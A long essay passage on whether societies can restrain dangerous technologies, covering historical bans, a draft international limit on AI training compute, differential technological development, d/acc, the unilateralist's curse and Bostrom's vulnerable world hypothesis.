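*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes three more examples of restraint, which its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Many countries have banned nuclear power or made it very expensive. Drug companies didn't deliberately infect volunteers to test the first Covid vaccines, though doing so might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner.

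Formal law was only part of the reason. A company that had infected volunteers against the rules would have lost its standing among doctors. Regulators also get blamed if they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well, so they tend to refuse. But taboos can be fragile. The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had increased more than twentyfold.

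These cases don't show how often restraint works. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts looked for cases where somebody had resisted by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then chose promising ones. That is a reasonable way to learn how restraint happens, but it leaves out the times when people gave in. In 1899, for example, governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to use shells that spread poison gas and, for five years, not to drop explosives from balloons. During the First World War, armies used gas on a huge scale, and both sides bombed cities from the air.

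The list of researched cases is also short. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists chlorofluorocarbons, land mines and several others as plausible examples that AI Impacts had not investigated as of the page's last update in October 2023. It also isn't clear that anyone was strongly tempted to pursue the technologies Heninger did study. Faster vaccine trials would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from them. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty about incentives the biggest reason to doubt its own examples.

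Some of the restraint was probably a mistake, too. AI Impacts estimates that avoiding nuclear power has caused thousands of deaths a year in some countries. So the list wouldn't show that societies refuse the right technologies, even if it proved that they can refuse valuable ones.

In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger argues that it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop an existing one from spreading, because once it exists, people have the designs and skills to make it and can see its benefits. His conclusion fits most of the cases here.

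### What made a ban workable?

The successful bans had several things in common. People had a substitute for what they gave up. Making the banned technology required something scarce, such as a special factory or a rare skill. Others could detect violations, and few people lost much by complying.

The United States tried to restrict strong encryption and failed. Until 1996 it classed encryption as a military good and used export rules to limit its wider use (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Encryption is mathematics, so programmers needed no rare material, and one of them published his code as a printed book that anyone could legally take abroad. Banks and online shops also needed encryption, and the government eventually relaxed the rules.

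| Restriction | Substitute? | Scarce input? | Visible violations? | Few losers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | Swords, in peacetime | Skilled smiths | Partly | Yes, in peacetime | Fewer guns for two centuries |
| Some DNA experiments | Safer experiments | Rare skills | Mostly | Yes | Held for seven months, then became rules |
| Biological weapons | Other weapons | No | No | Yes | One huge secret violation |
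| Chlorofluorocarbons | Yes | Few factories | Yes, in the air | Yes | Nearly complete success |
| Mirror organisms | Mirror molecules | Yes, for now | Partly | Yes | Held since 2024 |
| Strong encryption | No | No | No | No | Abandoned |

The table is a judgement on six cases, chosen partly because they are well known, so it can't prove that these conditions matter most. It does suggest that a ban can succeed without one or two of them. Mint's article lists five conditions for the mirror-life moratorium, including the absence of commercial investment, and suggests that it needed all of them at once. But governments banned chlorofluorocarbons even though they were a large industry, because the industry had something else to sell.

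Secrecy is most dangerous when a single violation could be catastrophic. The biological weapons ban met two of the four conditions, yet the Soviet Union was able to violate it for years.

### Artificial intelligence

Advanced AI is harder to ban than anything in the table, because the same system can write software, tutor a child and help someone attack a power grid. Companies also expect to make a lot of money from it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that a developer can train and release a system within a year and perhaps recover the cost a few years later, much sooner than the owner of a nuclear power station can. Violations are also hard to see. AI Impacts notes that a nuclear plant under construction is obvious, but a data centre training an AI may look like one updating a search engine.

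Developers train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute relies on this scarcity. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much training would produce one, they limit training to well below the amount they expect it would take.

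The limits count the basic arithmetic operations used in training.

| Operations used in training | What the draft agreement requires |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, took about four times the maximum computation to train. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips running at full capacity would need about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, so breaking it with a small hidden cluster would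 be slow.

Controlling the chips alone wouldn't be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring it. In ten years it would take less than 2 × 10¹⁹, which a home computer doing 100 trillion operations a second could finish in about two days. A single invention can also reduce the computing needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut it by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

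Scher and colleagues accept that continued research would eventually make consumer computers dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. They would therefore also ban research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered computers, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The ban would exempt AI for particular purposes, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, provided the work didn't advance general abilities.

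Their hope that the research ban would have "negligible collateral damage outside of AI" seems too optimistic. Manufacturers use many of the same techniques to make AI chips and the processors in phones and laptops, so a ban on better ways of making one would probably slow progress on the other. Climate scientists also use AI chips to run simulations. The draft would also allow restrictions on other routes to superintelligence, including connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain, which neuroscientists study for medical reasons. Officials could write careful exemptions, but they would repeatedly have to decide whether a discovery about brains or chips was also a discovery about AI.

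Much of the inseparability claim is therefore true of AI. Governments that controlled only large clusters of chips would eventually have to either extend the controls to smaller and smaller computers or restrict ideas, including some that are useful elsewhere. But even under the full draft, life would be far from pre-modern. Factories could go on making today's chips, and people would keep their computers and the AI systems they already use. They would go without later improvements, perhaps for decades. If those included cures for common diseases, the loss would be very large, and Kurzweil's question about cancer patients would need a serious answer.

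Other proposals are less specific. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public clearly wants them to go ahead. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft partly to describe what such a ban could look like. The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is about the speed of development rather than a ban.

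A person could reasonably support one request and reject the other. Someone who thinks developers will solve the safety problems if they have a few more years could want a slowdown but no ban. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe would find a slowdown inadequate, because developers would still reach it unprepared. The difficulty of separating dangerous systems from useful ones also affects the two requests differently. A ban needs a line between permitted and forbidden systems, whereas a slowdown could apply to all advanced AI but would delay the useful systems along with the dangerous ones.

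### Is technology one thing?

Many arguments about banning AI are really about technology in general. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks this is a confusion. In *The "technology" bucket error* (2023), she points out that a plough, a hair clip, a computer virus and a glucose monitor are all technology but have very little else in common. We can therefore infer little about AI from the benefits of past inventions. She adds that enthusiasts leave weapons out of their lists of technology's successes, and asks whether bans on weapons of mass destruction have held the world back.

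In a reply to her essay, Matthew Barnett defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb. He compared it to the rule against lying. People can follow that rule without believing that every lie is wrong, but they ask for strong evidence before they make an exception. He thinks most people are too pessimistic about new technology, and that a presumption in its favour corrects this bias. His argument is sensible, but it doesn't settle much about AI. Even Barnett thinks the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is far too high, and he supports careful regulation. Another commenter, Julian Hazell, observed that someone could expect AI to turn out wonderfully nine times out of ten and still find the remaining risk unacceptable.

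The more serious argument for treating technology as one thing is political. In 2023, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tried to understand why the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed warnings about AI with what he considered bad arguments. He suggested that they might believe society has a single dial for progress, so any call for restrictions, however narrow, also turns it down for housing, energy and medicine. On this view, a careful exception for AI would be best in theory but is too subtle for voters and officials to handle. Cowen had said something similar about Covid policy in 2020, when he argued that governments could send the public only very blunt messages.

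Mowshowitz thinks there is a lot of truth in this, and he would turn such a dial up as far as it would go. But he rejects using bad arguments to do it, and he wants people who worry about AI to campaign for faster progress elsewhere. His own Covid example also counts against the idea of a single dial. The public argued mostly about whether to do more or less, but policy on masks, surfaces and outdoor activities slowly became more sensible because some people kept insisting on the details.

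Restrictions do spread within a field. After the Chernobyl disaster, many people concluded that nuclear power should end, though the accident was at least as good an argument for safer reactors. AI Impacts reports that American safety rules have raised the cost of building a nuclear plant tenfold. The EU's rules for genetically modified crops came to cover gene-edited plants. These are good precedents for the fear that a ban on superintelligence would grow into heavy regulation of ordinary software.

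Restrictions that spread from one field to technology as a whole are much harder to find. Italy banned nuclear power without giving up electricity, and neighbouring France kept running reactors. Countries that gave up biological weapons still built a huge biotechnology industry, and chemists kept inventing refrigerants after chlorofluorocarbons were phased out. Some restrictions also loosened over time, including those on recombinant DNA, encryption and gene-edited plants.

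The inseparability claim is false as a general law, because governments have banned particular products for decades while the rest of technology advanced. The record is much less encouraging about AI, because no past ban has stopped a profitable, general-purpose technology that the great powers were already competing to develop. The agreement Scher and colleagues want would have to do that with almost no violations. If it worked, people could keep fertiliser and vaccines, but they would probably have to accept slower progress in computing as well as in AI.

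## Can protective technologies be developed before dangerous ones?

Differential technological development is the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. A ban has to last as long as the danger does, which may be forever for some technologies, but a delay could be enough if people use the time to build a defence. If the policy works, people can eventually have most of what a ban would have denied them.

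Bostrom (2002) named the policy in *Existential Risks*. He thought that nobody could reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it could be made without rare materials or big factories. But governments and funders have some influence over how fast each technology develops, and so over which comes first. In biology, he wanted them to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostic tests, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

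In 2019 Bostrom extended the principle to technologies that could devastate civilisation without ending it. He said researchers shouldn't work on enriching uranium with lasers, should think twice before improving the machines that synthesise DNA, and should press ahead with better ways of spotting disease outbreaks.

### Why the order matters

Bostrom has conjectured that unless science effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could possibly give them. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, calls this the technology completion conjecture. If it is true, a permanent ban is hopeless, but people could still change the order in which inventions arrive. Sandberg imagines a history in which vaccines came before long sea voyages. The epidemics that followed Columbus might have killed far fewer people in the Americas, and we would still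 have both ships and vaccines today. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after ocean-going ships, and Chinese doctors were inoculating against smallpox by 1549.

Suppose a cheap method of building viruses arrives in 2035 and good protection against pandemics arrives in 2045. Each year in between carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the protection works perfectly once it exists. These numbers are invented.

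| What people change | Method arrives | Protection arrives | Unprotected years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2035 | 2045 | 10 | 9.6% |
| Delay both by four years | 2039 | 2049 | 10 | 9.6% |
| Speed up both by four years | 2031 | 2041 | 10 | 9.6% |
| Delay only the method by four years | 2039 | 2045 | 6 | 5.9% |
| Delay the method and speed up protection, each by four years | 2039 | 2041 | 2 | 2.0% |

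Only the gap between the arrival of a dangerous technology and the arrival of protection against it matters, so slowing down or speeding up all technology doesn't help. Nobody has to give up the dangerous technology permanently. Bostrom argues that even when protection can't come first, a shorter gap gives people a better chance of surviving through other countermeasures or luck.

The example depends heavily on how well the protection works. If the protection only halved the yearly risk, people would still face a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe every year afterwards, or about 39 per cent over a century. Saving a few years at the start would then matter much less than finding a better defence.

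### Safety, defence and substitutes

Efforts to make innovation responsible usually deal with one technology at a time. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) argued in *Differential technology development* that funders and governments should also consider how technologies affect each other. They distinguished technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it. The climate policy and biology examples below are partly theirs and partly Sandberg's, with a few additions.

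| Category | Effect | Climate | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Does gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe | Coal power | A cheap method of building viruses |
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology | Carbon capture | DNA machines that refuse dangerous sequences |
| Defensive | Reduces the risk and leaves the technology as it is | Sea walls | Outbreak detection, air disinfection |
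| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar power | Vaccines that don't need a live virus to deliver them |

The categories overlap a little. For instance, Sandberg counts seat belts as defensive, though they are part of the car. But the categories make it easier to see that a government has several ways to reduce a risk and doesn't have to target the dangerous technology directly.

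Solar power is the best evidence that a deliberate push can work. According to Sandberg, the price of a panel has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings cut it by nearly 90 per cent. Solar power couldn't compete on price for decades, but it survived because people kept paying for it anyway. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. That is encouraging in the case of coal, which does its damage slowly, but with an engineered virus there wouldn't be decades for a substitute to get cheaper.

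Safety technology is also harder to add late. In the 1960s the United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg notes that the military resented the locks and adopted them slowly, and that somebody may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

### A worked example: an engineered pandemic

Sunstein's objection to precaution applied to the virus-building method because a ban could delay vaccines. A government that wanted protective technologies to come first could slow the method's spread and still let vaccine makers use it. It could stop funding both experiments that make viruses more contagious and attempts to make the method easy for beginners. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply DNA and screen each order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines. Sandberg wants research into better screening,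 since comparing orders with a list of known pathogens could miss a new one.

Meanwhile the government would speed up detection, air disinfection and vaccines. Suppose that each infected person infects three others about five days later.

1. Laboratories that routinely sequence sewage notice the virus when 1,000 people have it. Doctors might otherwise have noticed it at 100,000, about three weeks later.
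2. Half of all infections happen in the shared air of public buildings, and ultraviolet lamps there prevent 70 per cent of those. Each person now infects 1.95 others on average. The outbreak is slower, but within 100 days it would still reach hundreds of millions of people.
3. Good masks, which the government has stockpiled, halve what remains. Each person now infects 0.975 others, so the outbreak shrinks. About 15,000 more people catch the virus in the next 100 days.
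4. A vaccine arrives. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, has set a target of 100 days from identifying a virus, compared with about eleven months for Covid.

The third step leaves little margin, but falling slightly short wouldn't be a disaster. If masks prevented 45 per cent of the remaining infections instead of 50, the number of new cases would grow about fourfold in 100 days, which hospitals in most countries could probably manage.

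Unlike vaccines, lamps and masks can also work against a virus that nobody has identified. In a 2022 experiment, ultraviolet lamps removed more than 90 per cent of the airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber within minutes, but how well they work outside the laboratory is much less certain. A randomised trial in South Australian nursing homes, published in 2025, found no clear fall in the rate of respiratory infections when the homes put ultraviolet units in shared areas. Residents also infect each other elsewhere, and the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but the 70 per cent figure now looks optimistic.

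Somebody has to pay for all this before there is a pandemic. Suppose lamps cost an employer $100 a year per worker, save $60 in sick days, and are worth another $150 to the people the workers would have infected. The total gain is $110, but the employer loses $40 and so doesn't buy them. A subsidy of a little over $40 would change that. Detection and stockpiles have no obvious private buyer, so governments would have to fund them. Bostrom thought in 2002 that spending a larger share of defence budgets on such things would probably be cost-effective, even ignoring the risk of extinction.

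A decade without a pandemic wouldn't show that the funding had worked, because most decades would pass without one anyway. It would be better to test each defence separately. Officials could place disguised orders for dangerous genetic sequences and count how many the suppliers caught. They could also time how long laboratories take to detect a harmless test sample in sewage, and how long companies take to make a vaccine against an unfamiliar virus. Success would mean getting good results on these tests before beginners could use the method.

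### Defensive acceleration and coceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, popularised a similar idea in the technology industry. He wrote *My techno-optimism* in November 2023 as a 10,000-word reply to Andreessen's manifesto for technology, according to Fortune (2023). Buterin agreed that people usually lose a great deal when technology is delayed, but he thought AI was different enough to deserve unusual care. He called his programme "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

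Bostrom's principle concerns only whether a technology raises or lowers the risk. Buterin also cares about who ends up with power, and prefers defences that people can use without trusting a central authority, so the two disagree about some technologies. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing as vigorously as possible, but a surveillance network controlled by one government would do badly by Buterin's criteria, however many attacks it prevented.

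The label has since broadened. *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin 2024), a talk at an Ethereum conference, included longevity research as well as computer security, defence against disease and physical resilience. The start-up investor Entrepreneur First runs a programme called def/acc, which 80,000 Hours mentions in the introduction to its interview with Buterin. In a January 2025 update, Buterin added measures in case defence doesn't keep up with AI. He would first make people who use, deploy or develop AI legally liable for the harm it does. Although d/acc is meant to avoid central control, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if liability wasn't enough.

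Nielsen calls his position "coceleration", the acceleration of both safety and capabilities. He dislikes the choice between speeding up AI while denying the danger and treating stopping as the only answer. Safety, in his sense, includes laws, institutions and a population's immunity to disease, along with well-behaved machines, and a civilisation has to keep supplying enough of it as each new technology arrives. Unlike Bostrom's principle, the word "coceleration" doesn't imply slowing anything down. That could be a weakness, because safety has to catch up with the danger, and speeding both up equally doesn't close the gap. Some kinds of safety, such as long trials, are also hard to speed up.

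In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) argues that companies supply safety well when their customers can see the danger and are the ones who suffer from it. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after several crashes, and rival manufacturers learned to build safer planes. Companies do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to see, or falls on everyone, as with carbon dioxide or leaded fuel. Nielsen complains that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to make protective technologies as profitable as dangerous ones. He suggests a tax on dangerous AI, something like a carbon tax. This would at least raise money for defence, but it is hard to set a tax for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and nobody would be able to collect it afterwards.

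### Mistaking danger for protection

Much protective research is dual-use, meaning it can also be used for harm. Virologists have defended experiments that make viruses more contagious by arguing that they help predict the next pandemic. Some researchers have proposed vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals, so that the animals stop passing diseases to people. Sandberg lists these vaccines as a biosecurity risk because they rely on viruses that copy themselves. A missile shield might also make a country feel safe enough to attack first.

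Funders can partly avoid the problem by choosing defences that are hard to misuse, such as masks and ventilation systems. *Beyond Defensive Technology* raises the more ambitious possibility of technologies that work only when used for defence. This would be very useful for vaccines and missiles, but a machine would need to recognise its user's purpose, which is hard even for people.

Bostrom considers research that helps attackers and defenders equally neutral for security, or an advantage if a responsible country does it first, but nearly every government believes it is responsible.

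Forecasters can also be wrong about what a technology will do. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to design surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no use for his work and let him publish it, and American engineers used a translation to help design stealth bombers. Manufacturers replaced ammonia, a refrigerant that sometimes leaked and killed people, with refrigerants that turned out to damage the ozone layer.

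Bostrom's own example, superintelligence, probably best shows how hard it can be to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. In *Existential Risks*, he listed it among the technologies especially worth promoting because it could help with so many other dangers. He acknowledged that it was itself dangerous, but reasoned that people would have to face it at some point anyway. Ord has since judged AI with aims opposed to ours to be the largest existential risk of the century. Both could be right if a safe superintelligence would protect people and an unsafe one would kill them. In that case, the advice to speed up protective technologies is no help until developers know which kind they are building.

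Sandberg accepts that forecasting often fails, but suggests that a danger is easier to foresee if it comes from a defining feature of the technology, if the technology improves in small steps, or if it spreads slowly enough for people to watch. For example, physicists could tell that nuclear bombs would be far more destructive than ordinary ones before anybody had built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.

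He is also somewhat reassured by the number of funders, because a good project needs only one to recognise it. If 20 funders each have a 20 per cent chance of seeing that a defence is worth funding, and they judge independently, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will. But the same arithmetic applies to mistakes. If each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a protective one, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them funds it. Having many independent funders is therefore an advantage for masks and lamps, where a mistake wastes money, but for experiments on viruses, where a mistake could start a pandemic, it would be safer if funders had to agree.

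### Has anyone changed the order?

Sandberg's clearest current example is encryption. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the codes that protect banking and private messages. In August 2024, the US government published standards for codes that should resist such a computer. It had estimated that moving its own systems to such codes would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. By October 2025, Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, reported that more than half of the traffic it saw from people already used such codes, though nobody was known to have a computer that could break the old ones.

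Encryption that resists quantum computers is a success, though an unusually easy one. The defence is software, and a handful of companies could install it for billions of people through routine updates. The success may also be incomplete, because spies can record messages today and decode them once a powerful enough quantum computer exists. The new encryption therefore has to be in use before that computer exists, by as many years as people need their messages to stay secret.

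In 2025 the American government slowed both dangerous research on pathogens and some work on vaccines. In May President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous experiments on pathogens in countries such as China, and to suspend them at home until new rules were ready. That month his health department also announced $500 million for universal vaccines, which would use inactivated virus, an older method, to protect against whole families of viruses. In August the department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, saying they didn't protect well enough against respiratory infections. Many vaccine scientists thought this a serious mistake, because mRNA had produced some of the first Covid vaccines. If they are right, the cuts slowed a useful defence, and it is hard to say whether that outweighs the limits on dangerous experiments.

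Private investors have also started to fund the idea. In November 2025 OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a start-up that wants biological defences to improve as fast as AI does. The sum is small compared with the billions OpenAI spends on making AI more capable, and the investment is too recent to have shown results.

### When no defence is possible

Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean cheap, simple instructions for causing catastrophic damage. He first thought that the laws of physics and the available technology determined whether such a recipe could exist, but he now thinks it also depends on what people have done beforehand. A virus that would be catastrophic for one population might have almost no effect on another that is already immune. If a defence is developed first, it can therefore limit the harm from a would-be recipe for ruin to that of an ordinary crime.

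He also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin coating that stops it from reacting. Nobody there has seen a fire, since carbon dioxide puts out ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so one intense spark with a little added oxygen could ignite the sand, and the fire might spread across the planet. The inhabitants would think this absurd until they understood the chemistry, and then any of them could do it. It is hard to see what protection they could build in advance.

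Nielsen calls a recipe "dominant" if it is extremely difficult to defend against, no matter what other technologies people have. His example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he finds logically possible but implausible. He takes self-copying machines more seriously, because something like them has transformed the Earth before, when early microbes filled the air with oxygen. He thinks the only protection against a dominant recipe is probably to suppress the branches of science that lead to it.

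Bostrom similarly writes that differential development is no solution on its own where protective technology is much harder to develop than destructive technology, or where attackers would keep the advantage even at the highest level of technology. In 2002 he described a scenario in which a laboratory has built an assembler, a machine that makes objects atom by atom, and destructive self-copying machines would be far easier to make than any defence against them. He wanted governments to limit the use of assemblers and monitor them closely until the defence was ready, and to use force as a last resort against countries that refused. If the defence was never ready, those limits would be permanent.

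This policy therefore avoids the dilemma only when a defence is possible, people can recognise it, and somebody will pay for it in time. Pandemics may well meet those conditions, since clean air and early warning would help against nearly any airborne virus. Mirror bacteria may not, which is a good reason to avoid making them. With AI, Sandberg wants researchers to find reliable ways to make powerful systems safe before anyone builds them. If they can't, a delay that people accepted as temporary would become a ban.

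## What would enforcing a restriction require?

If no defence against a technology is possible, people may have to restrict it for as long as anyone could misuse it, and someone would have to make everyone comply. How hard that is depends on how many people could break the rule and how much damage one violation would do. Governments can enforce some restrictions with inspectors and fines, but preventing the worst dangers might require closer monitoring than any society has ever had.

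### How one actor can defeat a restriction

Suppose that 20 countries could each cool the Earth by spraying particles into the stratosphere. Each studies the question separately, and 19 decide against it. The other thinks the benefits outweigh the dangers and goes ahead, so everyone has to live with the result. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the term "unilateralist's curse" for this problem, in which the most optimistic of several actors decides for all of them because each can act alone.

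If each of the 20 countries independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one does. The calculation is the same as for the 20 funders who might mistake a dangerous project for a protective one. To bring the chance that any country goes ahead below 1 per cent, each country's chance would have to be under about 1 in 2,000. Real governments read the same reports and talk to each other, so their mistakes aren't independent, and 64 per cent is probably too high.

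In this model, each actor wants what is best for everyone, but one of them misjudges what that is. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that when several people could each act without the others' agreement, each should be more reluctant to act than their own judgement implies. In one of their examples, a sole decision-maker should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If four people could each act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. This advice works only on people who care about the common good, so it can't replace enforcement.

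*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that humanity owes a great deal to people who acted alone. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity may not have done more good than harm in the past. But releasing a virus can't be undone, whereas a hospital could have stopped handwashing if it hadn't worked.

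A single country can also block an agreement. If a treaty needed 190 signatures and each country had an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing, there would be an 85 per cent chance that at least one would refuse. Even if every country signed, the restriction could still fail later because somebody cheated.

### Individuals, rival states and everyone at once

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom sorts dangerous technologies by who would do the damage and why. Each kind needs different enforcement.

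| Danger | Who would cause it | Could enforcers miss a few? | What enforcement needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy (type 1) | Individuals and small groups | Only if each attack does limited damage | Police who can stop people beforehand |
| Attacking first pays (type 2a) | A few powerful states | No | An authority that can control states |
| Small harms add up (type 2b) | Millions of people and companies | Yes | Ordinary penalties, and states willing to impose them |

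He also describes a type 0, an accident that careful people cause because they don't know about the danger. Enforcement does little to prevent this until somebody suspects the danger.

A type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build a weapon in a year. If the weapon were one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if it were a germ that could kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks somebody would probably destroy civilisation within a few years.

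His example of type 2a is a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. In the real Cold War, each side had submarines that could hit back after an attack, so neither gained much by striking first. Without that deterrent, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and fear alone could have started a war. Watching ordinary citizens would not reduce this danger. It might even make things worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on the power of modern states to tax, conscript and persuade their people.

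As an example of a type-2b vulnerability, Nick Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the world by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius. Dangerous levels would take time to build up, so a government could fine polluters afterwards instead of having to catch every one in advance. The hard part would be getting enough governments to impose the fines.

### If nuclear bombs had been easy to make

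Bostrom's main example of type 1 is the bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had also discovered this easy method, and asks what he could have done about it.

Szilard would want his colleagues to stop publishing. Few would listen unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Suppose he and Albert Einstein persuaded President Roosevelt to shut every university physics department. The physicists who lost their jobs would wonder what the government was hiding, and some would work it out. One of them would tell a friend or publish it in protest. Even if nobody talked, scientists abroad would eventually make the same discovery.

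After the first few cities were destroyed, governments would try to ban the materials used to make the bombs, though people can hardly live without metal. To enforce the bans, police would raid homes and pay informers, and might execute offenders on the spot. In a worse scenario, order would collapse and factions would fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody could build one. The survivors would still remember the method, so the danger would return as soon as they relearned how to make glass and electricity.

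### Four possible remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe: restricting technology, changing human motives, creating extremely effective policing, and establishing effective global governance.

He expects only limited help from restricting technology. A general halt is unrealistic and would mean permanent stagnation, while narrower restrictions protect people only from the dangers they cover.

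Changing motives doesn't look promising against type 1 either. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. At today's population, that is more than 8,300 people. He estimates that even halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

Halving the number of willing attackers may reduce the risk only slightly, because nobody knows how many it would take to destroy civilisation. Suppose the world contains 8,300 willing attackers, and the number needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, such as 1 to 10, 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000. Cutting the total to 4,150 helps only if the number needed lies between 4,150 and 8,300. If fewer are needed, the remaining attackers are still enough. On these assumptions, the cut would remove about 8 per cent of the risk.

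Motives matter more in type 2a, because only a few governments have to change. Two nuclear powers that trusted each other as much as Finland and Sweden do would have little reason to strike first. For type 2b, Bostrom guesses that half the world's people might do something disastrous to save less than 1 per cent of their income. Doubling the amount people would sacrifice to avoid causing harm would prevent disaster only if the temptation lay between the old limit and the new one.

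### Stopping people before they act

That leaves policing and governance. For type 1, states would need to watch people closely enough to catch anyone who began preparing an attack. Bostrom calls an extreme version of this the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts a "freedom officer" if it detects anything suspicious. The officer can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how a government might use the system.

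He calculates that at about $140 a year per person, this would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's income. At today's population, the total would be about $1.2 trillion a year. He thinks the spending might even pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

The system would also make mistakes. Suppose it caught 99 per cent of 8,300 plotters and accused one innocent person in 10,000. It would accuse about 830,000 innocent people, roughly 100 for each plotter it caught. Bostrom thinks the public might accept locking up that many innocent people for each plotter after terrorists had destroyed a few great cities. But the system would still miss 83 plotters. The world might survive 83 nuclear explosions, horrifying as they would be, but it might not survive 83 people who could each release a virus that killed billions.

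Waiting for clear evidence of danger might not work, because an enforcement system takes time to build. A blogger might explain how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon, leaving governments only hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and not using it fully until it is needed. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on for its own purposes.

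### A government that other governments obey

Preventing a type 2a catastrophe would require something stronger than today's treaties. A world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send in inspectors, or keep some weapons itself in case a state tried to rearm. Such an authority would also matter for type 1, because a country that refused to monitor its own people could let one of them kill billions elsewhere. Bostrom compares such a country, even if it refused out of respect for privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

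The authority enforcing a restriction wouldn't have to be democratic. A single superpower could do it if it were strong enough to impose its will in an emergency.

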